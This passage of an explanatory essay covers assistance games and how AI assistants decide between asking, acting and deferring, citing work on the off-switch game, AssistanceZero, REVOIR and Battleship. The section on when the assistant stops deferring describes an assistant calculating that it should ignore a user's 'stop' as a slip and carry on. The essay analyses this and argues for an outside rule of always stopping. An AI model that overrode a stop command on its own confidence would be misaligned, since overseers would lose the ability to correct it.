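Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested a larger case, in which a simulated person steered a robot around a grid where some areas were worth more than others. An "expert" demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. An instructive demonstration also visited the other good area. Across 500 random sets of preferences, robots did better after the instructive demonstrations on all of the paper's measures. Similarly, in the folder example, a user who drags one old draft into an archive, when dragging all of them would be less trouble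 than explaining, may be showing the assistant what to do with the rest.

### Learning and acting together

Many systems separate learning from acting. On the podcast TalkRL, the researcher Rohin Shah describes a design with two modules, one that tries to figure out what people want and another that then tries to do it. In an assistance game, a single plan covers both learning and acting, so the assistant can start work before it has finished learning and ask questions after it has started. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the advantages with a robot cook.

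The robot knows that someone wants a pie, but not whether the filling should be apple, blueberry or cherry, and the person is out of the room. All three pies need dough, so the robot makes it now and asks about the filling when the person comes back. A system that had to finish learning before it acted would have to wait or guess. If waiting to ask would leave too little time to bake the pie, the robot can plan to use the filling that people like most.

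In another version, the robot knows that the person wants apple pie, but some of the apples may have worms in them, and it doesn't know whether wormy apples should go in the compost or the bin. It should ask only if it finds worms. Suppose it finds them one time in five, knowing the answer then adds 3 to the reward, and asking subtracts 1. Before the robot has seen the apples, the answer is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 on average, which is less than the 1 that asking subtracts. A system with a single learning phase at the start would therefore never ask. A robot that can wait asks when it finds worms, gaining 3 − 1 = 2 in those cases, or 0.4 on average. The evidence that answers about goals lose value quickly doesn't count against waiting here, because the question about worms doesn't concern any earlier step.

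The robot can also learn what the person wants without asking. In a third kitchen, the person wants either a chocolate cake or a cherry pie, and both recipes need dough. Picking up the dough first would be quickest, but the robot couldn't learn from that which dessert the person wants. Someone who wants cake and knows that the robot is watching picks up the chocolate instead, and the robot can start helping with the cake. This is like the office-supplies example, with the person's own work as the message.

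An assistant can also learn from what the person did before it arrived. Shah argues in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* that people have already arranged the places they live and work in to suit themselves, so a robot can infer some of what they want from the state of those places. An unbroken vase on a table suggests that people have taken care not to knock it over. Shah warns that this kind of inference can bias the robot towards leaving everything as it is. Old drafts may be in a folder because the user wants them, or only because the user never got round to deleting them.

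Whether an assistant behaves this way depends on its training. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, argue that rating one reply at a time discourages clarifying questions, because the benefit of a question comes in a later reply, which the rating doesn't cover.

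### Letting the user stop an action

One special case is the *off-switch game*, from a 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell and others. The assistant is considering an action and can take it, drop it, or propose it and let the person stop it.

Suppose an assistant has found a cheaper hotel and is about to cancel the user's existing booking. Cancelling has a utility of 6 if the user would approve, and −10 if they chose that hotel for a reason, such as a wedding being held there. Leaving the booking alone has a utility of 0. Let p be the probability that the user would approve. Then:

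cancel now = 6p − 10(1 − p) = 16p − 10

let the user decide = 6p + 0 × (1 − p) = 6p

The second line assumes that the user stops the cancellation exactly when they don't want it.

| Probability that the user approves | Cancel now | Leave the booking | Let the user decide | Gain from letting the user decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | −5.2 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.625 | 0 | 0 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
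| 0.90 | 4.4 | 0 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The last column is the value of information from a perfect answer to "Shall I cancel?" Giving the user a chance to stop the action is therefore a way of asking about it, and it has value only while the assistant is unsure whether the action is good or bad. An assistant that knew the user would approve, but couldn't tell whether cancelling was worth 3 or 6, would gain nothing from the off switch.

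If the user is reliable, the gain is never negative, which is Good's theorem applied to two actions. In *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) describes the result in terms of oversight: a machine that is uncertain about utility has an incentive to get supervision.

The assistant also learns from being stopped. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, treats switching a robot off as a choice, since the person could have left it running. A robot that someone shuts down in a panic should infer that whatever it was about to do was terrible. Milli adds that how people step in is also informative, because someone who sees a small mistake will probably correct it and keep the off switch for a disaster.

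All of this assumes that the user pays attention. If hotel users were as careless as the testers in Anthropic's trial of approval prompts, and stopped only 13.6% of the cancellations they didn't want, the off switch would be worth 0.136 instead of 1 at p = 0.9.

### When the assistant stops deferring

Users also make mistakes in the other direction, by stopping things they would have wanted. Suppose they press the wrong button 10% of the time, whichever button that is. Letting the user decide is then worth:

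0.9 × 6p − 0.1 × 10(1 − p) = 6.4p − 1

Giving the user a say beats cancelling straight away only while p is below 0.9375. Above that, the assistant expects to do better by not giving the user a say. If the user manages to stop it anyway, by this calculation it should treat the "stop" as a slip of the finger and carry on. Starting from p = 0.99, a "stop" lowers the probability of approval to about 0.92, and cancelling is worthwhile whenever that probability is above 0.625.

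Uncertainty makes an AI defer to people only until it has learned everything it thinks they can teach it. After that, it has no more reason to let them stop it than an AI that had a fixed goal from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could be catastrophic, calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

One reply is that this is fine if the assistant is right. A user who meant to cancel the booking and hit the wrong button would be glad to have it cancelled. It is also hard to become certain enough when a lot is at stake. With a reliable user and a penalty of 0.1 per question, the assistant should keep checking until the chance of a mistake falls below about 1 in 100 if the mistake is worth −10, or about 1 in 10,000 if it is worth −1,000.

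Both replies assume that the assistant's probabilities are right, and people who worry about fully updated deference mostly worry that they will be wrong. Hadfield-Menell has a relevant result about a robot that takes orders. The robot must sometimes depart from its orders to do better than it would by following them. But if its model of the person leaves out something the person cares about, it will keep taking bad actions with some probability, however long it observes.

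For an assistant in use today, the numbers support a simple rule of always stopping when told to. If p really is 0.97, giving the user the final say loses 0.31 on average, because the user sometimes stops the assistant by mistake. If the assistant believes p is 0.97 but it is really 0.5, giving the user the final say saves 4.2. The rule therefore comes out ahead if overconfidence of that size occurs more than about 7% of the time, and a user who stops something by accident can usually start it again. The ledger of permissions that Tang and colleagues propose could include such a rule, but the rule has to come from outside the assistance game.

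### A wrong model of the person

More evidence makes a belief more accurate only if the assistant understands how the evidence arises. In the folder example, the probability that the user wants the old drafts gone starts at 0.2. Suppose the assistant assumes that a user who wants to keep the drafts has a 20% chance of opening one in any week, and that a user who wants them gone never opens one. Each week without an opened draft multiplies the odds that the user wants them gone by 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. After 26 weeks without an opened draft, the probability reaches 0.988, and the assistant deletes the drafts without asking.

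But many people keep old drafts as a record and rarely look at them. For these users, half a year without looking at the drafts is almost no evidence, and the probability should have stayed close to 0.2. If the assistant had had less data, it would have asked.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues give a similar case with a robot that opens doors. It watches a person, misjudges which door they want and opens the wrong one. The researchers propose that the robot instead open whichever doors would let the person reach more places, without inferring a goal. It would leave shut a door too small to use and another that leads somewhere the person can already reach. This method avoids confident mistakes about intent, but it can't be used to decide whether to delete something, because deleting always leaves the user with fewer options.

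The designer of an assistant has to choose how much it should infer from a person's behaviour. In their grid experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to perfect the robot assumed the person's moves to be. The robot did best when it assumed they were somewhere between random and perfect. It learned nothing if it assumed they were random, and if it assumed they were perfect, many different preferences would explain the same path.

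Assuming that the person is teaching is even riskier. Suppose the office-supplies robot expects a teacher, but the person with θ = 0.49 simply makes what they like best, two staples. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.446, which rules out the true value. In this short game, it would have made 90 staples anyway, but in a longer one it could never learn the true value. Milli proves that in any game with a shared payoff, assuming that people act to get what they want is more robust than assuming that they are teaching, and experiments with human data support this. The teaching assumption made the paperclip example work, but it is a poor default for an assistant that meets strangers.

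### Working out a shared code

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study whether a person and an assistant who start with no conventions can come to understand each other's hints, as two people do when they work together for long enough. In each of T rounds, the person sees an intent and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the intent, and responds, and then both see a reward between 0 and 1. The intent can change from round to round, but not in response to anything the assistant does.

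They measure success by *assistance regret*. A pair of policies consists of a rule for the person, from intents to actions, and a rule for the assistant, from the person's actions to responses. Take the pair that would have earned the most over all T rounds. Then, for a fraction α:

assistance regret = α × (total reward of the best pair) − (total reward actually earned)

With 10 intents and 5 possible actions on each side, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or about 30 billion, ways to pair a rule for the person with a rule for the assistant, which is far too many to try them all. The assistant's rule lists one response to each action the person might take, and the person chooses the action whose response best suits the current intent. Each response added to the list helps, but it helps less the more responses there already are. For problems with diminishing returns like this, efficient methods can guarantee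 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give algorithms for the person and the assistant that reach this level. With α set to 1 − 1/e, regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. In the long run, the two earn at least 63% of what the best pair would have earned. The researchers also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised methods could solve a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. This limit holds even if a single program controls both players, so poor communication isn't the cause.

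The 63% is a worst-case minimum, and an ordinary pair may do much better. But reaching it is slow. When regret grows as T^(3/4), making the average regret per round ten times smaller takes ten thousand times as many rounds. If the two sides start with a shared code that links sequences of the person's actions to the assistant's policies, it takes only a hundred times as many. A language model and its user start with a far richer shared code, which is an argument for building assistants on language.

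The assistant can use many learning methods, provided that it adapts quickly, but the result also requires the person to follow an algorithm and change policy rarely so that the assistant can keep up. Real users follow no such algorithm, but the advice to change rarely still applies, since someone who keeps changing what they mean by "tidy up" is hard to learn from. In a related game, where the user is still discovering their own preferences, Hadfield-Menell found that the result can be arbitrarily bad if the person encodes messages in one way and the robot decodes them in another.

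### Building houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in toy worlds with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues studied a much larger one in the block-building game Minecraft. The goal is to build a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, following a transparent blueprint that only the person can see. Correctly placing or breaking a block earns both players 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses them 1. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, but real houses have enough structure for the assistant to guess what comes next.

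PPO, a standard training method, failed because nearly every block the assistant placed early in training was wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing and built 0% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped a little. They warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might learn to stop the person from building to earn the points itself.

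Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search program uses these predictions to try out sequences of moves and picks the most promising, much as AlphaZero does in chess. The network then learns from the moves the search chose.

The method also needs a simulated person to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people. Simulated people that only maximised points built much faster than the real ones and predicted their moves badly. Those that only imitated the recordings built too slowly. The best combined the two, imitating people while planning ahead. The following comparison of different kinds of assistant uses that simulated person.

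| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Blocks the person placed or broke |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts what a lone builder would do | 2.3% | 240 |
| The same, then trained to imitate a human helper | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

AssistanceZero also did well with real people. Each participant built the same house alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in random order after a practice round. They rated the imitation-trained assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one case, it had built the walls one block too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

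So an assistant can learn a complicated intent from ordinary work and a few corrections, without asking questions. The assistant in this experiment couldn't ask any, because players can only move, place blocks, break blocks or wait. Mistakes are also easy to fix, since either player can break a misplaced block. The experiment is good evidence that large assistance games are solvable, but it doesn't test the choice between asking and acting.

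### What a trained network has learned

The theory describes an assistant that keeps a belief about the user's intent and acts on it. Modern assistants are neural networks, and training a network in an assistance game rewards it for behaving as such an assistant would. Many internal procedures could produce the same behaviour on the training examples. Some keep track of what the user might want, while others are habits that happen to work, such as "when someone breaks a block, break the ones next to it". The two kinds may produce different behaviour in situations that training didn't cover, which is where deferring to the user matters most.

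AssistanceZero partly answers this, because part of its network outputs a probability for each type of block in each position, and anyone can compare those numbers with the finished house. It also worked on houses it hadn't seen in training. But Laidlaw and colleagues found that it did equally well without search, when the part of the network that proposes moves chose them directly. That part doesn't have to use the predicted probabilities, so predicting the house well doesn't show that the assistant would hold back when its prediction is uncertain.

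Laidlaw and colleagues suggest doing the same for language models. The actions would be chat messages. One language model would play the user, working from a written description of a task, and another would judge at the end whether the task was done. Because the reward comes at the end of the conversation, the assistant would be rewarded for asking questions that lead to a better result. The judge would know the true task, so the assistant would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user into thinking it had succeeded. But an assistant trained this way would learn the habits of simulated users, including how patiently they answer.

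The other route is to leave the model unchanged and do the calculation outside it, as Dong and colleagues do for questions and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do for a version of the assistance game. Anyone can then read the probabilities behind each decision to ask or act, and be sure that the decision followed from them. However, the method is slow, and the probabilities may still be wrong.

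## Acting first and learning from the reaction

An assistant can often start on a request and learn what the user meant from their reaction. Unlike in the off-switch game, where the user reacts to a proposal, the user here reacts to work the assistant has already done, so the assistant makes some progress even if it learns nothing.

### One action with two purposes

Engineers studied this problem before AI assistants existed. In 1960 the Soviet scientist Alexander Feldbaum developed *dual control theory*, which deals with controlling a system whose behaviour is partly unknown. Each action both changes the system and shows how it responds. Someone driving an unfamiliar car might brake early at the first junction, which slows the car and shows how sharp the brakes are. Control and learning can conflict, since an emergency stop on an empty road would teach the driver more but delay the journey.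 Feldbaum showed that dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of a task, can in principle find the best balance. The calculation is often too large, so engineers mostly use approximations.

An assistant's action reveals something about the user's intent only if users with different intents would react to it differently. The assistant learns almost nothing from deleting the temporary files without telling anyone, because few users would notice and respond, whatever they had wanted.

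Training can produce informative actions without anyone programming them. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained two programs, a "principal" and an assistant, to collect one of two kinds of object on a small grid. Only the principal knew which kind to collect. Neither could send messages, so the assistant had to work out the target from how the principal moved. In a version where the principal lost points for moving, the pair scored 3.6, of which the assistant earned 3.2. The principal scored 1.2 alone, and the pair scored 4.0 when the assistant knew the target from the start. In some experiments, assistants learned to seek information and even ask questions using only their movements. People who took the principal's place also scored significantly higher with the assistant than without it.

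### Testing a driver's attention

A machine can also act mainly to provoke a reaction. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, designed a self-driving car that tests whether the driver of a nearby car is paying attention. It might edge into the other driver's lane, brake slightly in front of them or inch forward at a junction. At each step, the car tries to maximise:

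reward = H(belief before) − H(belief after) + λ × (reward for driving well)

The difference between the two entropies is the information gained about the other driver. The number λ (lambda) controls how much weight the car gives to its ordinary driving goals, including avoiding collisions. The researchers set λ by experiment.

To plan a test, the car needs to predict how each kind of driver would react. Sadigh and colleagues learned a general model of driving from recordings made in a simulator, then gave collisions less weight to represent a distracted driver. Suppose 90% of attentive drivers would slow down when the car edges towards them, compared with 20% of distracted ones. If the two kinds are equally likely at first, a driver who doesn't slow down has a 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%, chance of being distracted. If the car had stayed in its lane, both kinds of driver would have carried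 on as before, so the car would have learned very little.

In simulations of all three situations, the car that tested drivers estimated their attention more accurately than one that only watched, which sometimes classified distracted drivers as attentive. Testing drivers also gave significantly better estimates in an experiment with real people, some of whom the researchers distracted with mobile phones.

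The test can inconvenience or endanger the other driver, who never agreed to take part. An attentive driver has to brake or speed up unnecessarily. A distracted driver keeps going and ends up closer to the other car, so the test is most dangerous for the drivers it is meant to identify. The reward accounts for collisions but not alarm or lost time, and Sadigh and colleagues leave it to later research to find out how far people would accept such tests. Because the reward includes information gain, the car also has a reason to test a driver whose attention makes no difference to its plans.

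A test can also change what it measures. After a car edges into their lane, a driver will probably be more alert for the next few minutes, so their behaviour during that time is a poor guide to how they usually drive. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, raises a related problem. When a vehicle explains a manoeuvre to its own driver or prepares them to take over, it helps to shape the behaviour it uses to assess their state.

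Gentler experiments change the person's options instead of startling them. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, give the example of someone walking through a maze to a target that their helper doesn't know. The helper chooses which doors to unlock, and the person sees the layout before setting off. If one corridor leads to several possible targets, the person's route doesn't show which they want, but a different layout might. The researchers prove that the helper can learn the goal efficiently if its choices have enough influence on where the person can go. In their experiments, it learned much more this way than by watching someone in a fixed maze. But a badly chosen layout sends the person on a detour.

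Sadigh and colleagues suggest that a robot helping someone steer could commit to one goal to see whether the person objects. An office assistant that did this would be doing something it suspected was wrong and leaving the user to fix the result. It can usually avoid this by choosing trial actions that do part of the job whichever of the likely goals the user has.

### Cleaning the folder before asking

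The narrow clean-up is an action of this kind, because the user wants the temporary files gone whichever reading is right. Suppose the assistant does it straight away and reports what it did. With probability 0.8 that was all the user wanted, and the utility is 10. With probability 0.2 they also wanted the old drafts gone. If they notice that the drafts are still there, they ask for them to go too, which costs 1 and leaves a utility of 9. If they don't notice, the utility stays at 4. Let q be the probability that such a user notices:

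value of acting first = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (9q + 4(1 − q)) = 8.8 + q

Asking first is worth 9, so acting first is better once q is above 0.2. If the user always notices mistakes, acting first is worth 9.8. Writing a message takes the user 1 unit. Every user has to write one if the assistant asks first, but only the one in five who needs a correction has to if it acts first.

If p is the probability that the user wants the drafts gone, acting first is worth 10 − 6p + 5pq. This is more than 9 when p is below 1 ÷ (6 − 5q).

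| Chance that the user notices (q) | Value of acting first when p = 0.2 | Acting first beats asking when p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 9.0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 9.3 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 9.7 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 9.8 | 1 |

So an assistant hardly ever needs to ask about the drafts in advance if its user is attentive, but should ask over almost the same range as before if the user is inattentive. These figures assume that reading the report doesn't make the user any worse off. If reading it left every user 0.2 worse off, acting first would be better at p = 0.2 only if q were above 0.4.

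The narrow clean-up is safer to try first, because the assistant can still delete the drafts afterwards. If it starts with the wide one and deletes the drafts permanently, the user's objection comes too late to get them back.

### How REVOIR compares a question with a correction

Most methods for deciding when to ask assume that the conversation ends once the assistant acts. REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues published in September 2026, drops this assumption. It works with any language model without further training.

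The assistant's belief about what the user wants is a weighted list of guesses in plain language (five in one experiment), such as "wants the driving time to Portland, Oregon" and "wants the driving time to Portland, Maine". After each new message, the language model can keep, drop or replace guesses. The researchers take the weights from the model's ratings of how well each guess fits, rather than from the probabilities it gives to strings of text, which shift with typos and sentence length.

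Next, the model proposes one or more actions and scores each of them against each guess. If the conversation ends with the action, then:

value of acting = the largest, over proposed actions, of (the weighted average score − the cost of the action)

If the user can correct the assistant, acting has a further benefit. REVOIR picks a guess according to its weight, simulates how a user with that intent would respond, updates the belief and works out what acting again would be worth:

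value of acting = value if the user accepts the action + expected value of acting again after a correction − expected cost of the correction

For a question, it simulates the answers in the same way:

value of asking = average value of acting after the answer − cost of the question − cost of the answer

The assistant asks if the value of asking is higher, and otherwise acts. (Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use "value of information" for the average value after the answer. Under the definition used so far, it is that average minus the value of acting now.)

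Suppose someone asks how long the drive to Portland takes, and the assistant gives Oregon a weight of 0.7 and Maine 0.3. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and each extra message subtracts 0.1. If the assistant gets only one attempt, answering for Oregon has an expected value of 0.7. Asking which Portland the user means is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the assistant should ask. If the user can correct a wrong answer, answering for Oregon has an expected value of 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.97, so the assistant should answer.

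That changes again if a wrong answer does damage before the user corrects it. If the damage is h, acting first is worth 0.97 − 0.3h, which is below 0.8 when h is above about 0.57. Showing a wrong driving time does far less harm than that, but booking a non-refundable hotel in the wrong Portland might do that much.

### What REVOIR achieved

The first experiment used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 questions that each have several correct answers, depending on what the person asking meant. One language model played the user and another scored the final answer from 0 to 1. Human checkers agreed with the simulated user on 72 of 89 decisions about whether to accept an answer, and with the scoring model on 41 of 57 judgements of quality.

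When the assistant's answer ended the conversation, REVOIR scored higher than versions of the same models that reasoned step by step and decided when to ask. Two other methods, choosing questions by information gain and asking until uncertainty fell below a set level, scored slightly higher than REVOIR. But with GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR.

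When the user could correct the answer, REVOIR scored highest. In a test with a small Llama model, allowing corrections led REVOIR to ask fewer questions and lowered its combined number of questions and corrections, while that total rose for every other method.

Without REVOIR, GPT-5.4-mini gained little from a higher reasoning setting, and it asked very few clarifying questions at any setting above low. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether to ask.

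The other experiment used ADAPT, a simulated kitchen with over 230 objects. An assistant has to prepare something such as an omelette while respecting preferences the user hasn't mentioned, like non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences for users like those in the examples and 56.0% for new ones. A policy trained for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without any examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, but it asked only an eleventh as many questions.

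The kitchen results are impressive, but they concern choosing good questions, not acting first. REVOIR asked all its questions before it started cooking, and its plan was final, so nobody could correct it halfway. Only the question-answering experiment tested an action that the user could correct. That action was a written answer, which wasted the user's time if it was wrong but had no other effect.

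The simulated user in that experiment was also set up to object whenever an answer missed the point, which in the folder example would mean q = 1. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tried an "inattentive" simulated user, and report that REVOIR remained effective when its model of the user was inaccurate. They call testing with real people an important next step.

REVOIR looks only one step ahead, so it would miss pairs of questions that are useful only together, like the two about Sam and the report. It also cannot properly combine asking questions with doing part of the task, such as deleting the temporary files while waiting for an answer about the drafts.

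### Questions and shots in Battleship

Games let researchers count how often people ask and how often they act. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) adapted Battleship for two partners. A "Captain" hunts for ships hidden on an 8 × 8 grid, and a "Spotter" who can see the whole board answers yes-or-no questions. On each turn the Captain either asks a question or fires at a square, with at most 15 questions and 40 shots per game. A shot is a trial action because it may hit a ship and always shows what was in the square.

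The researchers also wrote a simple rule for choosing between the two. Let h be the Captain's best chance of a hit now, and h′ the best chance after hearing the answer, averaged over "yes" and "no". Then:

ask if 0.95 × h′ > h

Without the factor of 0.95, the Captain would ask whenever an answer might help at all. With it, if the best shot has a 50% chance of hitting, the Captain asks only if a question would raise that chance above 52.6%. Unlike REVOIR, the rule does not count the value of what the action itself would reveal, so it slightly favours asking.

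Forty-two people played 126 games. They asked about 8 questions per game, as did GPT-5, the strongest of the three models that played Captain. The people and GPT-5 both asked several questions early and saved some for later. The two weaker models, GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout, asked 14 or 15 per game, and Llama-4-Scout tended to use them all up at the start. It could not have learned anything new from 18.5% of its questions.

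Among the human players, pairs who asked more questions generally did better. The weaker models struggled mainly because they used the answers poorly. When a Bayesian program picked better questions for them, their targeting score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by less than 0.03. When the program also chose the shots and decided when to ask, Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76, above the 0.72 that GPT-5 scored by itself. With this help, Llama-4-Scout beat the human players in 82% of comparisons on the same boards.

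In Battleship, actions get more reliable responses than questions. A shot always shows whether it hit, while the human Spotters answered only 92.5% of questions correctly. With real users, questions often get the more reliable response, because users usually give some reply to a direct question but may not respond to a finished action.

### What silence means

Suppose the assistant has reported the narrow clean-up and hears nothing back. Users who wanted only the temporary files gone have nothing to add. Users who also wanted the drafts gone stay silent with probability 1 − q. By Bayes' rule:

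probability of intent B after silence = 0.2(1 − q) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2(1 − q))

If q is 0.9, silence lowers the probability from 20% to about 2%. If q is 0.5, silence lowers it only to 11%, and if q is 0.2, only to 17%. If the user never reads reports, it stays at 20%.

Reading too much into silence does little damage here, since the assistant would leave the drafts alone anyway. It does more damage when the assistant takes silence as approval for something it started itself. In the email assistant's week-long trial of a separate newsletter folder, suppose there is a 70% chance that the user likes the new arrangement, and the assistant wants to be 90% sure before making it permanent. A week of silence is enough only if at least 74% of unhappy users would have moved something back. If only 20% would have, the assistant should be about 74% sure, up from 70%.

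Repeating the trial may not help. Suppose the folder assistant does the same clean-up every month for six months, q is 0.5 and the user never asks for more. If q applied independently each month, the probability that they want the drafts gone would drop to 0.4%. But if q is 0.5 because half of users read every report and the other half read none, six silent months are no more informative than one, and the probability stays at 11%. In that case, an assistant that treats each month's silence as new evidence will become far too confident that the user wants to keep the drafts.

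The assistant can also learn little from silence until the user has had time to notice a mistake. If q is 0.5 but only a fifth of the users who notice do so within an hour, an hour's silence lowers the probability of a mistake from 20% to just 18%.

How likely a user is to react also depends on the task and the person. Salerno and colleagues found that how closely people monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how tired or short of time they are. As a user comes to trust a good assistant and stops checking its work, their silence becomes weaker evidence that it has done what they wanted.

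An explicit reaction is usually better evidence than silence. Almost anyone might fail to reply, but someone who wants to keep their drafts is unlikely to ask for them to be deleted. An assistant can also learn from a reply about something else. If the user answers "thanks, but keep the log files next time", they have evidently read the report, so their silence about the drafts is stronger evidence than no reply at all.

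### Helping users notice what the agent assumed

Even people who check carefully can miss an assumption. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) describe a teacher who asks an agent the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and 6 adults. The teacher checks that the price matches the website and fits the budget, then tells the agent to buy, unaware that there was a choice to make. The agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state, so the school has to pay a surcharge on arrival.

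Giving users a full record of the agent's steps is one remedy, but many struggle to find errors in such records. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites extensive earlier research in which explaining an AI's behaviour often failed to improve people's understanding or decisions.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried showing the alternatives instead. They gave 48 people with some statistical training two questions about data, such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. For each question, experts had specified several defensible analyses whose results ranged from negative to positive. People saw only the most negative or most positive analysis for one question, and three or nine analyses side by side for the other. The researchers measured how far each person's opinion moved towards an extreme result, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way).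 Seeing alternatives reduced this by about 0.28.

Few people thought of alternatives unaided. When asked what they would try next, only 6 of the 48 named a specific change to the analysis. Another 10 wanted to change the method or the variables but didn't say how. Using the 6 as an estimate would put q at 12.5%, too low to justify acting first on the folder. That comparison is unfair to the folder's owner, who knows their own drafts much better than these people knew the data. But it fits the teacher's case well, because neither the teacher nor these people had any reason to suspect that the agent had made a choice.

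So the wording of the assistant's report matters. A user who reads "I've cleaned up your folder" has no hint that anything remains, whereas "I've deleted the temporary files and left the 14 old drafts where they were" makes the assistant's choice clear. If the more specific wording raised q from 0.1 to 0.6, the value of acting first would rise from 8.9, just below asking, to 9.4, comfortably above it.

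Users can react sooner if they see the agent's choices while it is still working. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, tested a side panel called Sidecar. In it, a second, smaller model follows the agent's work and lists decisions the user never specified, such as the formula a party-planning app uses to calculate how many dishes to prepare. The panel also suggests ideas to explore and lets the user chat about the task without disturbing the agent. Because a separate model picks out the decisions, the user doesn't have to rely on the agent to mention them.

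Sixteen employees of a large technology company each did two tasks, one with Sidecar and one without. The tasks were either making short videos or building small web applications. Six participants spotted a decision they didn't want while the agent was still running. One said that without the panel, they didn't really understand what the agent was doing until they saw the finished screen. Participants also felt more involved in the work with Sidecar, giving a median rating of 5 out of 7, compared with 3.5 without it.

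But their rating of mental demand doubled, from 2.5 to 5. Some of the effort was useful thought about the task, and some went into working out how a suggestion related to the agent's work. The participants weren't working on their own tasks, and several mentioned the tool's novelty. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the listed decisions from the effect of the chat and the suggestions.

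Sidecar also shows that silence is hard to interpret, even when people can see the agent's choices. Of the 112 decisions and suggestions it displayed, people opened 45 and dismissed 5. Most of the rest got no response, though people often read an item and moved on without clicking. One designer ignored details of an algorithm because she had deliberately left such things to the agent and wanted to hear about spacing and fonts instead. Her silence meant that she had no preference about those details, not that she approved of them or had overlooked them.

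Pu and colleagues warn that someone who ignores the panel during one demanding wait has not asked to see less of it. They recommend that the system propose any adaptation and let the user accept or decline. The email assistant could do the same after its silent week by asking whether to make the newsletter folder permanent. By then the user has seen the arrangement working, so the question is easier to answer than at the start.

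## Reversible experiments and side effects

The email assistant can safely try out a newsletter folder because the user can drag the messages back in a few seconds. If it unsubscribed from the newsletters instead, the user would have to find and rejoin each list. Trying an action is a sensible way to learn what someone wants only if its side effects are easy to undo, so an assistant needs a way to tell which actions qualify.

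### Four questions about undoing an action

A reversible experiment is a trial action that someone can undo with known effort and expense within a known time, provided they notice that they should. To check whether an action qualifies, the assistant can ask whether anyone can restore the earlier state, how much effort and expense that would take, how long it will remain possible, and whether anyone will notice the need in time.

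| Action | Can anyone restore the earlier state? | Cost | Time limit | Will anyone notice in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a draft email | Yes, by deleting the draft | Almost nothing | None | It hardly matters, because an unsent draft affects nobody |
| Moving a file to the trash | Yes | A few clicks | Until the trash empties, often after about 30 days | Only if the user looks for the file or reads a report |
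| Sending an email | No, except in the first few seconds with some services | A correction or an apology | A few seconds | The recipient will, but the user may not |
| Making a payment | Partly, through a refund | Fees, effort and the recipient's cooperation | Whatever the bank or seller allows | Usually, on the next statement |
| Reading a private file | The file is unchanged, but the assistant may keep what it read | Clearing every place that stores it | Until the information reaches someone else | Probably not |

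Payments and sent emails are hard to undo because someone else already has the money or the message. For such cases, *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, recommends *compensation*, a further action that makes up for the first, such as a refund. Even after a refund, the user has still gone without the money for a time.

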